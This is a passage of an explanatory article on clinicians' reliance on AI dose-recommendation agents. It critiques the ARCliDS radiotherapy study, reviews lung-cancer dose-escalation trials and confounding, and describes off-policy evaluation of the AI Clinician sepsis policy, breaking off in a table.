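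The 2024 preprint *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, by Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, lists five residents and one lung specialist among the nine lung evaluators, and one liver specialist among the eight liver evaluators. It also names 13 of its own authors as participants, one of whom supervised the project and is an inventor on the ARCliDS patent application. Outside clinicians might have viewed the software less favourably, although many of the participants' remarks were critical.

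### Two screens for each patient

The first screen resembled what an oncologist would see two-thirds of the way through a course. It showed the patient's history, the dose on the CT scan and the dose-volume histograms. For lung patients, it also showed PET scans from before and during treatment. For liver patients, it showed an MRI scan and liver function results from before and during treatment. The clinician entered a dose per fraction for the rest of the course, rated their confidence from 0 to 5 and could add a remark.

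The second screen showed the agent's recommended dose and the chart of predicted TCP and NTCP at every available dose. The clinician then entered a dose and a confidence rating again, with no way to see the first answers. Hiding the first answers made them harder to repeat mechanically, but some small changes in dose may only mean that the clinician had forgotten the first number.

Clinicians' answers to four questions were added up to give a trust score out of 5. The score included one point each for finding the predicted outcomes, the uncertainty of those predictions, and the uncertainty of the recommended dose reasonable, and two points for agreeing with the recommended dose.

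The patients came from ARCliDS's training data. Niraula and colleagues point out that the clinicians had never seen these patients, but also expect the predictions to be better for them than for new patients.

### How the doses changed

| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Range between clinicians | 0% to 100% | 22% to 67% |
| Range between patients | 44% to 78% | 25% to 75% |
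| Changes that raised the dose | 31 of 41 (76%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |

The average dose did not shift significantly for most clinicians and most patients. Clinicians could still have changed doses often, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average and each test had only eight or nine pairs of doses.

Two lung evaluators did not change any of their doses. One, a resident, wrote that randomized trials had shown no benefit from dose escalation, which made it hard to have confidence in the recommendations. The same resident lowered one liver patient's dose from 7 to 4 Gy per fraction, close to the agent's 4.2 Gy. Niraula and colleagues reasonably conclude that how clinicians used the agent depended on the disease and on what they already believed about it.

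They also conclude that clinicians changed lung doses mainly to control more tumours and liver doses mainly to avoid complications. The evidence for this is weak. ARCliDS forces the probabilities of tumour control and complications to rise with dose, so whether clinicians raised or lowered a dose does not show why they changed it. A simpler explanation is that clinicians started near the standard dose and moved some way towards the agent's recommendation. In the preprint's case lists, the agent recommended more than the standard 2 Gy for all eight lung patients and less than the standard 10 Gy for eight of the nine liver patients, so moving towards it would have produced the same pattern.

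### Rejecting the dose but using the predictions

The agent recommended 2.9 Gy per fraction for one lung patient. Four of the nine clinicians commented on this case, so Niraula and colleagues list their doses in the preprint.

| Clinician | Dose alone | Dose with ARCliDS | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 4 years' experience | 2 Gy | 4 Gy | 2 |
| Resident, 2 years | 3 Gy | 3 Gy | 4 |
| Resident, 2 years | 2 Gy | 2.5 Gy | 1 |
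| Lung specialist, 17 years | 2 Gy | 2.2 Gy | 3 |

The first resident disagreed with the recommendation because it seemed too low. The chart showed the gap between tumor control probability and normal tissue complication probability widening as the dose rose, so the resident chose the maximum and asked why the agent had not recommended more. Over ten fractions, the maximum would double the remaining dose from 20 to 40 Gy. The second resident doubted the same chart, which showed an extra 10 Gy raising the complication risk by only four percentage points.

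Something similar happened with a liver patient. Without the agent's help, the liver specialist chose 10 Gy, with a confidence of 5. The agent recommended almost the same dose, 9.6 Gy, but the chart showed NTCP rising steeply with dose while TCP hardly changed. The specialist cut the dose to 3 Gy, with a confidence of 2, and expressed surprise that the agent had recommended such a high dose.

The TCP curves for liver patients are flat because the model learned from very few treatment failures. The agent apparently recommended 3 Gy because of this weakness in the data, and no one knows whether that dose would have been enough for this patient.

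The published paper describes bypassing the recommendation in order to lower NTCP as clinically desirable, because relying too much on recommendations could lead to errors. However, the chart and the recommendation come from the same outcome model, so a clinician who rejects the agent's dose can still be misled by the model's predictions.

The chart also helped clinicians find faults in the agent's recommendations. For another lung patient, the agent recommended 3 Gy, but the resident who had chosen 4 Gy in the earlier case settled on 2.2 Gy. The resident noted that the higher dose would add two points of tumour control and three of complication risk. The agent's basic reward, TCP × (1 − NTCP), is about 0.25 at 2.2 Gy and 0.24 at 3 Gy. Neither dose earns a bonus under the published rules, so the agent apparently failed to find the best dose by its own standard.

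Other remarks drew on information ARCliDS lacked. The lung specialist repeatedly warned about the oesophagus, which the NTCP leaves out. A resident asked whether the training patients had received durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug that has since become standard and is associated with more pneumonitis.

The lung specialist also doubted the accuracy of the NTCP and thought that for one patient it was, if anything, too low. The predicted risk of pneumonitis looks too high, but no one said so in the published remarks. At the recommended doses, it was between 42% and 65% for all eight lung patients, compared with an actual rate of about 24% in the training records. Clinicians may notice an implausible slope more easily than an inflated probability.

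One case in the liver remarks resembles the failure described earlier, in which the agent recommends a more usual dose for a fragile patient. Two clinicians chose 8 Gy because the patient's liver function was impaired, and the agent then recommended 9.1 Gy. The liver specialist kept to 8 Gy, but the other clinician went up to 9 Gy and gave the recommendation full trust. These cases are not a representative sample, because the clinicians left only 48 remarks and a few people wrote most of them.

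### A correlation that can arise without influence

The main statistical evidence that the agent influenced clinicians is a correlation between two differences: the dose chosen with ARCliDS minus the dose chosen alone, and the agent's dose minus the dose chosen alone. Niraula and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.53 for the lung and 0.60 for the liver, and take them as a sign that clinicians moved their doses towards the agent's.

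Both differences subtract the dose the clinician chose without the agent. When that dose happens to be low, both differences increase, which can produce a positive correlation by itself. This could happen, for example, if a clinician wavered between 2.0 and 2.4 Gy and ignored an agent that always recommended 2.5 Gy.

| Patient | First dose | Second dose | Change | Distance from agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
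| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent has no influence here, but the correlation between the last two columns is 0.71.

The effect is smaller if clinicians mostly repeat their first answers. If first and second doses have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, and the recommendations are unrelated to either, the shared term alone produces a correlation of at most √((1 − r)/2). The preprint reports rank correlations between first and second doses of 0.61 for the lung and 0.77 for the liver, which would give limits of about 0.44 and 0.34. These rough figures suggest that the shared term could account for most of the lung result and about half of the liver result.

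Niraula and colleagues do not discuss this problem. They report that very few changes went against the agent's advice, and several clinicians wrote that the recommendation or the chart had changed their minds. Some of the influence is therefore real, but the correlations don't show how much. The significance tests also treat the 72 decisions for each disease as independent, although each clinician made eight or nine of them.

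The study also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without ARCliDS. Some clinicians might have changed their doses simply because someone asked them twice, so the 57% and 47% cannot be credited entirely to the agent.

### Trust, confidence and standard doses

Trust scores were higher when the clinician's final dose was closer to the agent's, with correlations of 0.59 for the lung and 0.70 for the liver. This is partly because two of the five trust points are given for agreeing with the agent's dose. The score also predicted individual clinicians' behavior poorly. One physician gave every lung recommendation the full 5 points and changed no doses, while a resident gave a recommendation 1 point and moved their dose more than halfway towards it.

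*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors' ratings of how useful the AI's explanations were did not predict how closely they followed its advice.

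In the ARCliDS results, liver evaluators gained more confidence when they trusted the recommendation (a correlation of 0.32), but there was no clear relation for lung evaluators (0.11). Niraula and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that asking about confidence directly, with a single question, gave unclear trends.

Liver evaluators were more confident the closer their dose was to the standard 10 Gy. The correlation was 0.32 when they worked alone and 0.48 with ARCliDS. Niraula and colleagues suggest that clinicians felt validated when the agent agreed with usual practice. For the lung, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. Excluding the two clinicians who never changed a dose raised them to 0.25 and 0.29.

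Confidence also tended to rise when clinicians lowered a lung dose or raised a liver dose, although most changes were in the opposite direction. This may mean that the agent drew clinicians away from standard doses and left them less sure of their decisions. A preference for the standard dose could protect patients from bad recommendations, but it could equally keep them from benefiting from good ones.

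### Why closer agreement is not better treatment

Niraula and colleagues measured agreement between clinicians with a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient that gives the share of variation in dose due to differences between patients, rather than to differences between clinicians or chance. With ARCliDS, the coefficient rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for the lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for the liver. The 95% confidence intervals for the lung were about 0 to 0.43 before and 0.04 to 0.58 after, so the increase is very uncertain.

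Niraula and colleagues conclude that the agent reduced variation between physicians. But the coefficient can rise even if clinicians disagree as much as before. Suppose their doses for any one patient have a standard deviation of 0.3 Gy, and the average doses of different patients have a standard deviation of 0.1 Gy. The coefficient is then 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.10. If the agent's varied recommendations raise the standard deviation of the patients' averages to 0.15 Gy, and the standard deviation for each patient stays at 0.3 Gy, the coefficient rises to 0.20.

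Even real convergence would not show that the clinicians chose better doses. If all nine adopted the agent's dose, they would agree perfectly even if that dose was harmful. Some variation between doctors is surely noise, and patients would be better off without it. But disagreement can also be a sign that a case is difficult, and clinicians who all follow the same recommendation may all make the same mistake.

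Nagendran and colleagues found that prescriptions varied more when the advice was for a higher dose than doctors without advice prescribed, and less when it was for a lower dose. This happened whether the advice came from an AI or showed what other doctors had prescribed.

### What the study could not measure

Researchers usually define good and bad reliance by comparing a person's first decision, the advice and the final decision with a known correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes what it calls the traditional view, in which the important cases are those where only the person or only the AI was right at first.

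| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

How often people switch to an AI's recommendation is a separate measure from whether they were right to switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's views of their own competence affect their reliance on AI, reports both. The ARCliDS study could only measure something like switching, because no one knows which dose would have been best for each patient. Niraula and colleagues say they found no evidence of over-reliance, but their design could not have detected it.

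Niraula and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the changed decisions with, so they scored them using the agent's basic reward, calculated from ARCliDS's own predictions. The average lung score rose by 0.0011 and the median fell by the same amount, so more than half of the changed lung decisions scored worse. The average liver score rose by 0.0059. The researchers see an overall improvement because some of the gains were relatively large. But the differences are tiny, and a higher score would mainly show that clinicians had moved towards what the agent's designers chose to reward.

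The evidence is stronger for the study's broader finding that some clinicians ignored the agent, others judged its recommendations case by case, and several used its predictions to look for a different dose. The researchers could see these differences because they recorded exact doses and invited open-ended comments. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions, and that clinicians may be more cautious when a real patient will receive the dose.

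### A design that could separate good reliance from bad

A better study would randomly assign each decision to one of three conditions. In the first, the clinician would reconsider the case without a recommendation, to show how often clinicians change their minds without advice. In the second, the clinician would see ARCliDS's actual recommendation. In the third, the recommendation would contain a planted error that a panel of specialists had agreed in advance was unsafe, such as a high dose for a tumour beside an already heavily irradiated oesophagus. This would show how often clinicians follow bad advice.

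In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward prescribed drugs for six patients with sepsis before and after seeing advice that was safe for four patients and deliberately unsafe for two. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the labels marking advice as safe or unsafe.

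The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give the treatment automatically. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the recommended dose, as a fraction of the initial gap, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A study that measured only this movement, as the ARCliDS study mostly did, would have missed that doctors were more likely to stop unsafe recommendations.

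Researchers could measure influence without the shared term by showing different clinicians different recommendations for the same patient. If half saw 2.2 Gy and half saw 3.0 Gy, and their final doses differed on average by 0.4 Gy, the recommendation would have a weight of one half. The study should vary the chart separately, because some of the largest changes came from clinicians who disagreed with the recommended dose. It should also use patients whose data were not used to train ARCliDS.

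Planted errors have to be fairly obvious for a panel to agree that they are errors. Festor and colleagues caution that their extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice. Researchers could study subtler errors with simulated patients whose response to every dose is known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing the decisions a human makes with AI help against those of the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two.

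Imperfect advice can still be useful. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave critical care physicians recommendations that were often poor. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the advice probably helped by prompting physicians to reconsider. If so, a clinician who rejects ARCliDS's dose might still benefit from having seen it.

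Only real patients' outcomes can show whether assisted doses are better. Niraula and colleagues call for a randomized prospective study and suggest testing how clinicians respond to faulty advice. A trial would have to follow patients long enough to count tumours that return and injuries that appear late.

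## Higher doses in lung cancer, where records and randomized trials disagreed

ARCliDS has to predict whether each lung cancer patient would do better with a higher dose. Researchers can check this question against both records of past treatment and trials that assigned the dose at random. Most of the patients had stage III non-small-cell lung cancer, which has typically spread to lymph nodes in the chest and often cannot be removed by surgery. The usual dose has been 60 to 63 Gy since the 1970s. In the records, patients who received more radiation lived longer, but in RTOG 0617, a large randomized trial, patients assigned to the higher dose died sooner.

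### The evidence for going higher

In *Higher Biologically Effective Dose of Radiotherapy Is Associated With Improved Outcomes* (2012), Machtay, Bae and colleagues pooled data on 1,356 patients treated with radiation and chemotherapy in seven trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG), a North American cancer trials network. They calculated the biologically effective dose (BED) each patient had received and found that each additional gray was associated with a death rate about 4% lower.

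Going from 60 to 74 Gy in 2 Gy fractions raises the tumour's BED from 72 to 88.8 Gy. If the 4% reduction in the death rate per Gy of BED held over that whole range and the higher dose caused it, the death rate would fall by about half (0.96^16.8 ≈ 0.50).

Several small trials gave all their patients 74 Gy with chemotherapy and reported a median survival of about 24 months. In an earlier RTOG trial, median survival was 17.1 months for patients who received 60 Gy, but these were different patients, treated at different times.

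### RTOG 0617

The RTOG 0617 trial enrolled patients at 185 hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada between 2007 and 2011 and randomly assigned them to 60 or 74 Gy. Both groups received 2 Gy fractions and the same chemotherapy. Some patients in each group also received the antibody cetuximab, which did not alter the comparison between doses. The five-year figures in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Long-Term Survival Rates Improve Previous Estimates for Locally Advanced Lung Cancer* (2017).

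| | 60 Gy (217 patients) | 74 Gy (207 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 28.7 months | 20.3 months |
| Alive at two years | 57.6% | 44.6% |
| Alive at five years | 32.1% | 23% |
| Tumour regrowth in the treated region by two years | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Severe oesophagitis | 7% | 21% |
| Severe pneumonitis | 7% | 4% |
| Deaths attributed to treatment | 3 | 8 |

The death rate was 38% higher at 74 Gy than at 60 Gy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 76%. The trial's monitoring committee had closed the high-dose groups in June 2011, when an interim analysis showed that 74 Gy was unlikely to prove better. NRG Oncology (2019), the network that RTOG became part of, reported that the investigators thought 60 Gy should remain the standard.

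The 60 Gy group also outlived the patients in the small trials of 74 Gy. Survival had improved since the earlier trial's 17.1 months, but something other than dose was responsible. PET scanning, which 91% of the patients had before treatment, probably contributed. It can reveal distant spread that older scans missed, so patients with hidden advanced disease no longer enter stage III trials and lower the average survival. Anyone who compared recent patients at 74 Gy with earlier patients at 60 Gy would have attributed this improvement to the higher dose.

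### Higher doses with and without chemotherapy

Ramroth, Cutter and colleagues (2016), in *Dose and Fractionation in Radiation Therapy of Curative Intent*, pooled 25 randomized comparisons of higher and lower doses, with 3,795 patients. For each comparison they divided the higher-dose group's median survival by the lower-dose group's, so a ratio above 1 favours the higher dose.

| Chemotherapy | Comparisons | Survival ratio (95% confidence interval) |
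|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.22) |
| Before or after radiation | 2 | 1.29 (0.92 to 1.80) |
| During radiation | 5 | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.97) |

Patients who had radiation alone lived about two months longer with the higher dose. The ratio reached 1.47 in trials where the two doses differed by more than 10 Gy. Among patients who also had chemotherapy during radiation, the higher dose shortened survival, though this result comes mostly from RTOG 0617. Ramroth and colleagues suggest that the combined toxicity outweighed any gain in tumour control.

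The benefit without chemotherapy is less certain than it looks from the pooled figure. The ratio was 1.85 in trials from China and 1.04 in trials from elsewhere, and the interval for the trials from elsewhere included 1 (no effect). The Chinese trials tended to be more recent and to have younger patients, and Ramroth and colleagues could not separate the effects of location, recency and age.

Even the ranking of doses depends on how tumour regrowth is modelled. Tumours regrow during treatment, so Ramroth and colleagues subtracted 0.6 Gy of BED for each day after the first three weeks. Without that correction, the "higher" and "lower" dose groups would have been reversed in seven of the trials. With it, the doses compared in RTOG 0617 were equivalent to 49.7 Gy and 58.8 Gy. The gap was 9 Gy instead of 14 because the 74 Gy course took longer.

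If chemotherapy can reverse the effect of a higher dose, a dosing agent needs data on whether each patient is receiving chemotherapy. None of the 13 measurements that ARCliDS uses for lung patients includes this. The omission matters little while nearly all its patients have chemotherapy during radiation, but ARCliDS could not adjust its recommendation for a patient too frail to have chemotherapy.

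### How a harmful dose can look beneficial

Confounding by indication is distortion that arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. Oncologists are more willing to give high doses to strong patients with small tumours, who would probably live longer at any dose.

Suppose an oncologist treats 100 fit patients and 100 frail ones, and the higher dose lowers everyone's chance of surviving two years by ten percentage points. The oncologist, who doesn't know this, gives the higher dose to 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones.

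| Alive after two years | Standard dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Frail patients | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All patients | 38 of 100 (38%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

The higher dose is worse for both fit and frail patients, yet it looks 14 points better overall because most of the people who received it were fit. If a coin toss had chosen the dose, each dose would have gone to about 50 fit and 50 frail patients. Survival would then have been 50% at the standard dose and 40% at the higher one, a true difference of 10 points in favor of the standard dose.

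A learned simulator that includes fitness among its inputs could recover the right answer from these records. Without fitness, it would learn the bottom row, and an agent trained on it would recommend the higher dose for everybody. More data would not help, because a million such patients would give the same incorrect 14 points with a narrower margin of error. Statistical adjustment and off-policy evaluation can only correct for recorded reasons, and a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell may not be in the record.

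Records of the dose patients received can mislead in another way. A patient who deteriorates in the fourth week may stop treatment early and die soon afterwards. The records then show a low dose followed by an early death, although the deterioration caused both. Machtay and colleagues used received doses, whereas the RTOG 0617 investigators analyzed eligible patients in their randomly assigned groups, whatever dose they received.

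No one knows how much of the 4% per gray came from either problem. The pooled patients had all been in trials whose protocols set the planned dose, so their doctors had less freedom to choose it than the oncologist in the example. Trials that used different doses could also have differed in their patients, scans and chemotherapy.

ARCliDS forces predicted complications to rise with dose, but this constraint can't account for a harm that the simulator doesn't represent.

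### Outcomes missing from the objective

RTOG 0617 does not prove that ARCliDS's rising tumour-control curve is wrong. Tumours regrew somewhat more often at 74 Gy, but chance could explain the difference. The high-dose plans broke the protocol more often (26% against 17%), covered the target slightly less well and tended to have thinner minimum margins. The course also lasted seven and a half weeks instead of six, which gave surviving cancer cells more time to multiply. A higher dose to the same tissue over the same period might still control more tumours.

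However, poor planning does not seem to explain the deaths. Among patients whose plans followed the protocol and covered the target well, those who received 60 Gy still lived longer.

The investigators thought that radiation to the heart might be the best explanation. Patients died sooner when more of the heart received over 5 Gy or over 30 Gy, even after the investigators adjusted for other factors. The trial protocol suggested limits for the heart but did not enforce them, and planners trying to protect the lungs were likely to let the heart's dose rise. An optimizer also lets the dose rise in any organ that has no term in its objective.

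ARCliDS's lung reward counts only tumour control and pneumonitis, so it could have favoured the dose with worse survival. If 74 Gy had raised tumour control probability (TCP) from 0.60 to 0.65, and the trial's rates of severe pneumonitis were used as the normal tissue complication probability (NTCP), the basic reward, TCP × (1 − NTCP), would have risen from 0.56 to 0.62. In the trial, two-year survival was 13 percentage points lower with 74 Gy. ARCliDS also counts moderate pneumonitis, so its own figures would differ, but they would still leave out survival and effects on the heart.

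The same gap affected the external test of the 2021 agent. Niraula and colleagues generally scored a higher dose favourably when the tumour had not been controlled and the patient had no complications, but their test patients came from RTOG 0617, a trial in which a higher dose had shortened survival.

Adding a heart term to the reward would be difficult. Patients were randomly assigned to 74 Gy, but the size and position of the tumour largely determined how much radiation reached the heart, so the link between heart dose and death could be confounded. *Cardiac-sparing radiotherapy for locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer* notes that doctors have difficulty distinguishing deaths from radiation-induced heart disease from deaths from cancer. *Cardiotoxicity following thoracic radiotherapy for lung cancer* adds that heart disease was not a planned endpoint of RTOG 0617. *Optimal combination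 of heart and lung dose parameters in radiotherapy*, a 2026 study, cites conflicting results on the right dose limits and finds no consensus among researchers.

Like the dose to the heart, the dose to circulating immune cells may be an omission. *Higher Radiation Dose to the Immune Cells Correlates with Worse Tumor Control*, a later analysis of RTOG 0617, associates higher doses to these cells with worse tumour control and shorter survival. If the link is causal, a higher prescribed dose could undermine the tumour control it is meant to improve.

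Survival would be a more complete objective in one respect, because it includes every fatal harm, even those nobody thought to list. It can also differ from tumour control. In LungART, a trial of radiation after lung surgery, treatment improved local control, but damage to the heart and lungs cancelled out any gain in survival, according to *Cardiovascular Imaging for the Early Detection of Cardiotoxicity from Emerging Cancer Therapies*. But a patient's general health strongly affects survival, so a model that learned from survival in ordinary records would be especially vulnerable to confounding by indication. Using survival as the objective would also miss injuries that patients live with for years.

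### Aiming the extra dose at the remaining tumour

RTOG 0617 raised the dose to the whole target, while oncologists at the University of Michigan tried to raise it only where cancer remained active. *Effect of Midtreatment PET/CT-Adapted Radiation Therapy With Concurrent Chemotherapy* (Kong, Ten Haken and colleagues, 2017) describes their 42-patient trial, which supplied lung records for ARCliDS. After 40 to 50 Gy, each patient had a second PET scan, which shows tissue that takes up a lot of sugar, as active tumours do. The oncologists then shrank the target to the area still active and raised its dose as far as the 17.2% cap on pneumonitis risk and the limits for other organs allowed, up to a total of 86 Gy.

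The median dose was 83 Gy. After two years, 82% of patients had no regrowth inside the high-dose area, and 62% had none there or in nearby lymph nodes. In an earlier Michigan trial with doses of 63 to 69 Gy, the comparable figure was 34%. MDedge also reported from a conference that the patients did significantly better than others with the same stage of cancer who received standard doses. Neither comparison was randomized.

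Median survival was 25 months, shorter than the 28.7 months in the 60 Gy group of RTOG 0617. Kong and colleagues attribute this to their patients being sicker. Some needed oxygen at home, and 52% had the more advanced form of stage III disease, compared with 35% in RTOG 0617. That is reasonable, but differences between patients could also explain the gain over the earlier Michigan trial.

Tumour control also doesn't fully describe how these patients fared. Only 38% were alive without local or regional progression after two years, because many had died without recorded regrowth. Twelve had cardiac events, mostly fluid around the heart. Four died of massive bleeding, all with tumours that had invaded large blood vessels.

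Another problem with these records is that an agent could learn almost nothing from them about the standard dose, because all but one of the patients received at least 66 Gy. The oncologists also reduced the dose when an organ at risk would otherwise have exceeded its limit. A small tumour away from such organs could therefore receive more radiation than a large one beside the oesophagus, and the small tumour might well have been easier to control at any dose. This means the trial's dosing rule could produce confounding by indication even if every doctor followed it exactly.

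RTOG 1106 then tested the approach against 60 Gy in a randomized trial. *Primary Results of NRG-RTOG1106/ECOG-ACRIN 6697* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 127 eligible patients, about two-thirds of them assigned to adaptive treatment. Some of the figures below come from an earlier conference abstract, *NRG-RTOG 1106/ACRIN 6697* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2021).

| | Standard (43 patients) | Adaptive (84 patients) |
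|---|---|---|
| Average total dose | 60 Gy | 71 Gy |
| No local or regional progression at two years, central review | 59.5% | 54.6% |
| Alive at three years | 49.1% | 47.5% |
| Severe respiratory events | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| Severe cardiac events | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Primary tumour controlled inside the treated area at two years, hospitals' assessment | 58.5% | 75.6% |

The trial found no significant difference in its main measure of control, in survival or in the serious toxicities named in its protocol. On the standard dose, 59.5% of patients were free of local or regional progression, almost as good a result as the Michigan patients had on 83 Gy. The definitions were not identical, but the result suggests that much of the apparent improvement over the old figure of 34% had little to do with the extra radiation.

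The trial also tested whether the second PET scan could predict who would relapse. In the adaptive group, peak uptake fell by about half during treatment, but the size of the fall had no detectable relation to later progression. This weakens the case for any agent that adjusts the dose to such changes, although the trial may have obscured a real link. If boosting the dose to areas that responded poorly worked, patients with a poor early response could do as well as the rest.

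### The case for further trials

RTOG 1106 was small, and a rough calculation from its group sizes, ignoring incomplete follow-up, puts the effect of adaptive treatment on two-year control anywhere from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 13. Kong and colleagues used a lenient test that accepted a 15% chance of a false positive, yet the adaptive group still did slightly worse. This is evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

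Supporters of dose escalation also stress that RTOG 1106 showed no sign of the harm seen in RTOG 0617. NRG Oncology's *Summary of Research Results for NRG-RTOG 1106/ECOG-ACRIN 6697* (2025) suggests that adaptation at least partly reversed the life-threatening toxicity of a uniform high dose. The trial cannot establish this, because no group received a uniform high dose. The same rough method puts RTOG 1106's effect on three-year survival between a loss of 20 percentage points and a gain of 17. The 13-point loss at three years in RTOG 0617 is well inside that range.

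The most encouraging figure is the 75.6% control inside the treated area, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of the hospitals' own assessments. The hospitals also reported virtually the same rate of local or regional failure at three years in both groups, about 30%. The boost may have worked where the oncologists aimed it, while more tumours returned around the edges, where the adaptive plans had cut the dose. If so, a curve relating dose to tumour control could be accurate for the boosted tissue but not for the patient's chance of avoiding a relapse.

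*Simultaneous integrated boost of intensity‐modulated radiation therapy* argues that RTOG 0617 was a poor test of high doses because about half its patients were treated with an older planning technique, planners did not have to respect heart limits, and even 74 Gy was too little to eradicate these tumours. The objection about heart limits has some merit, but the one about technique is weaker because the trial's investigators found no significant relation between planning technique and survival.

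Newer support comes from a randomized trial in France, in which Pierre Vera and others compared a PET-guided boost with standard radiotherapy. According to The ASCO Post, they found "a meaningful local control rate", no difference between the groups in adverse events affecting organs at risk, and enough promise to justify a larger trial. These findings, as reported, do not show that the boost controlled more tumours than standard treatment did.

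According to Carter (2024), in *Stage III NSCLC*, the RTOG 1106 investigators do not want to take their regimen into a phase III trial and would rather study treatment that tailors both the dose and the target more closely to each patient. ARCliDS could help choose the dose, but not the target. A trial would need about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in two-year control from 60% to 70%, which is more than five times as many patients in total as RTOG 1106 had. It would also need new patients on current drugs, because nobody in RTOG 1106 received the immunotherapy that now commonly follows radiation.

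## A sepsis policy learned from hospital records

A randomized trial with 700 patients takes years, so researchers want to use existing records to estimate how well a dosing policy would work. One of the most closely examined attempts comes from intensive care. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis. Like ARCliDS, it learned from other doctors' decisions and leaves the final choice to a clinician. But it learned from 13,666 hospital stays with outcomes known within 90 days, compared with 67 lung patients for ARCliDS.

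Outsiders could also check the work, because the researchers published their code and anyone who meets the access rules can use the main database. Eckardt and colleagues found that few reinforcement learning studies in cancer had shared their data and code.

### How the AI Clinician learned

Sepsis can make a patient's blood pressure drop so low that organs fail. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance.

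Komorowski and colleagues took records from a Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step. A clustering program grouped the steps by similarity into 750 patient states for the agent. At each step the agent chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no earlier rewards.

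The researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. These frequencies served as a learned simulator. With only 750 states, a computer could find the best policy directly by repeatedly calculating the value of the current policy and switching to a better action wherever one existed.

They then tested the policy on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge because 90-day survival was not available. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the agent's policy at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9. The agent would have given less fluid on average than the clinicians did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%.

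A value of 84.5 implies a death rate of about 8% or less, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Halving the death rate by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate's credibility depends heavily on how they calculated it.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

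Nobody had treated patients according to the AI Clinician's policy. Off-policy evaluation tries to fill this gap by giving more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have recommended. A patient's importance weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each decision:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)].

Here π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and π_old(a|s) is the probability that the clinicians took it. If clinicians gave a drug to a quarter of the patients in a given state and the new policy always gives it, each patient who received the drug has a weight of 4 because they also represent three who did not. The patients who did not receive it have a weight of zero.

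The basic method multiplies each patient's outcome *R* by the weight and divides the total by the number of patients. A few enormous weights can then produce absurd answers. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, obtained values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

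V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This keeps the estimate within the possible range, but it introduces a bias that can be large when few records count.

Suppose a policy recommends a single action at each of five decisions, and clinicians took that action with probability 0.3 each time. The probability that a record matches the policy at all five decisions is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, so about 24 of 10,000 records match. Each matching record has a weight of about 412, and the rest have a weight of zero. The effective sample size, the number of patients who inform the estimate, is therefore about 24. If a fifth of them died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 10,000 informative records, the margin would be less than one percentage point. With ten such decisions, probably none of the 10,000 records would match.

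Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's authors, measured this loss with a similar agent trained on the same Boston database.

| Patients in the test data | Number | Average number of four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
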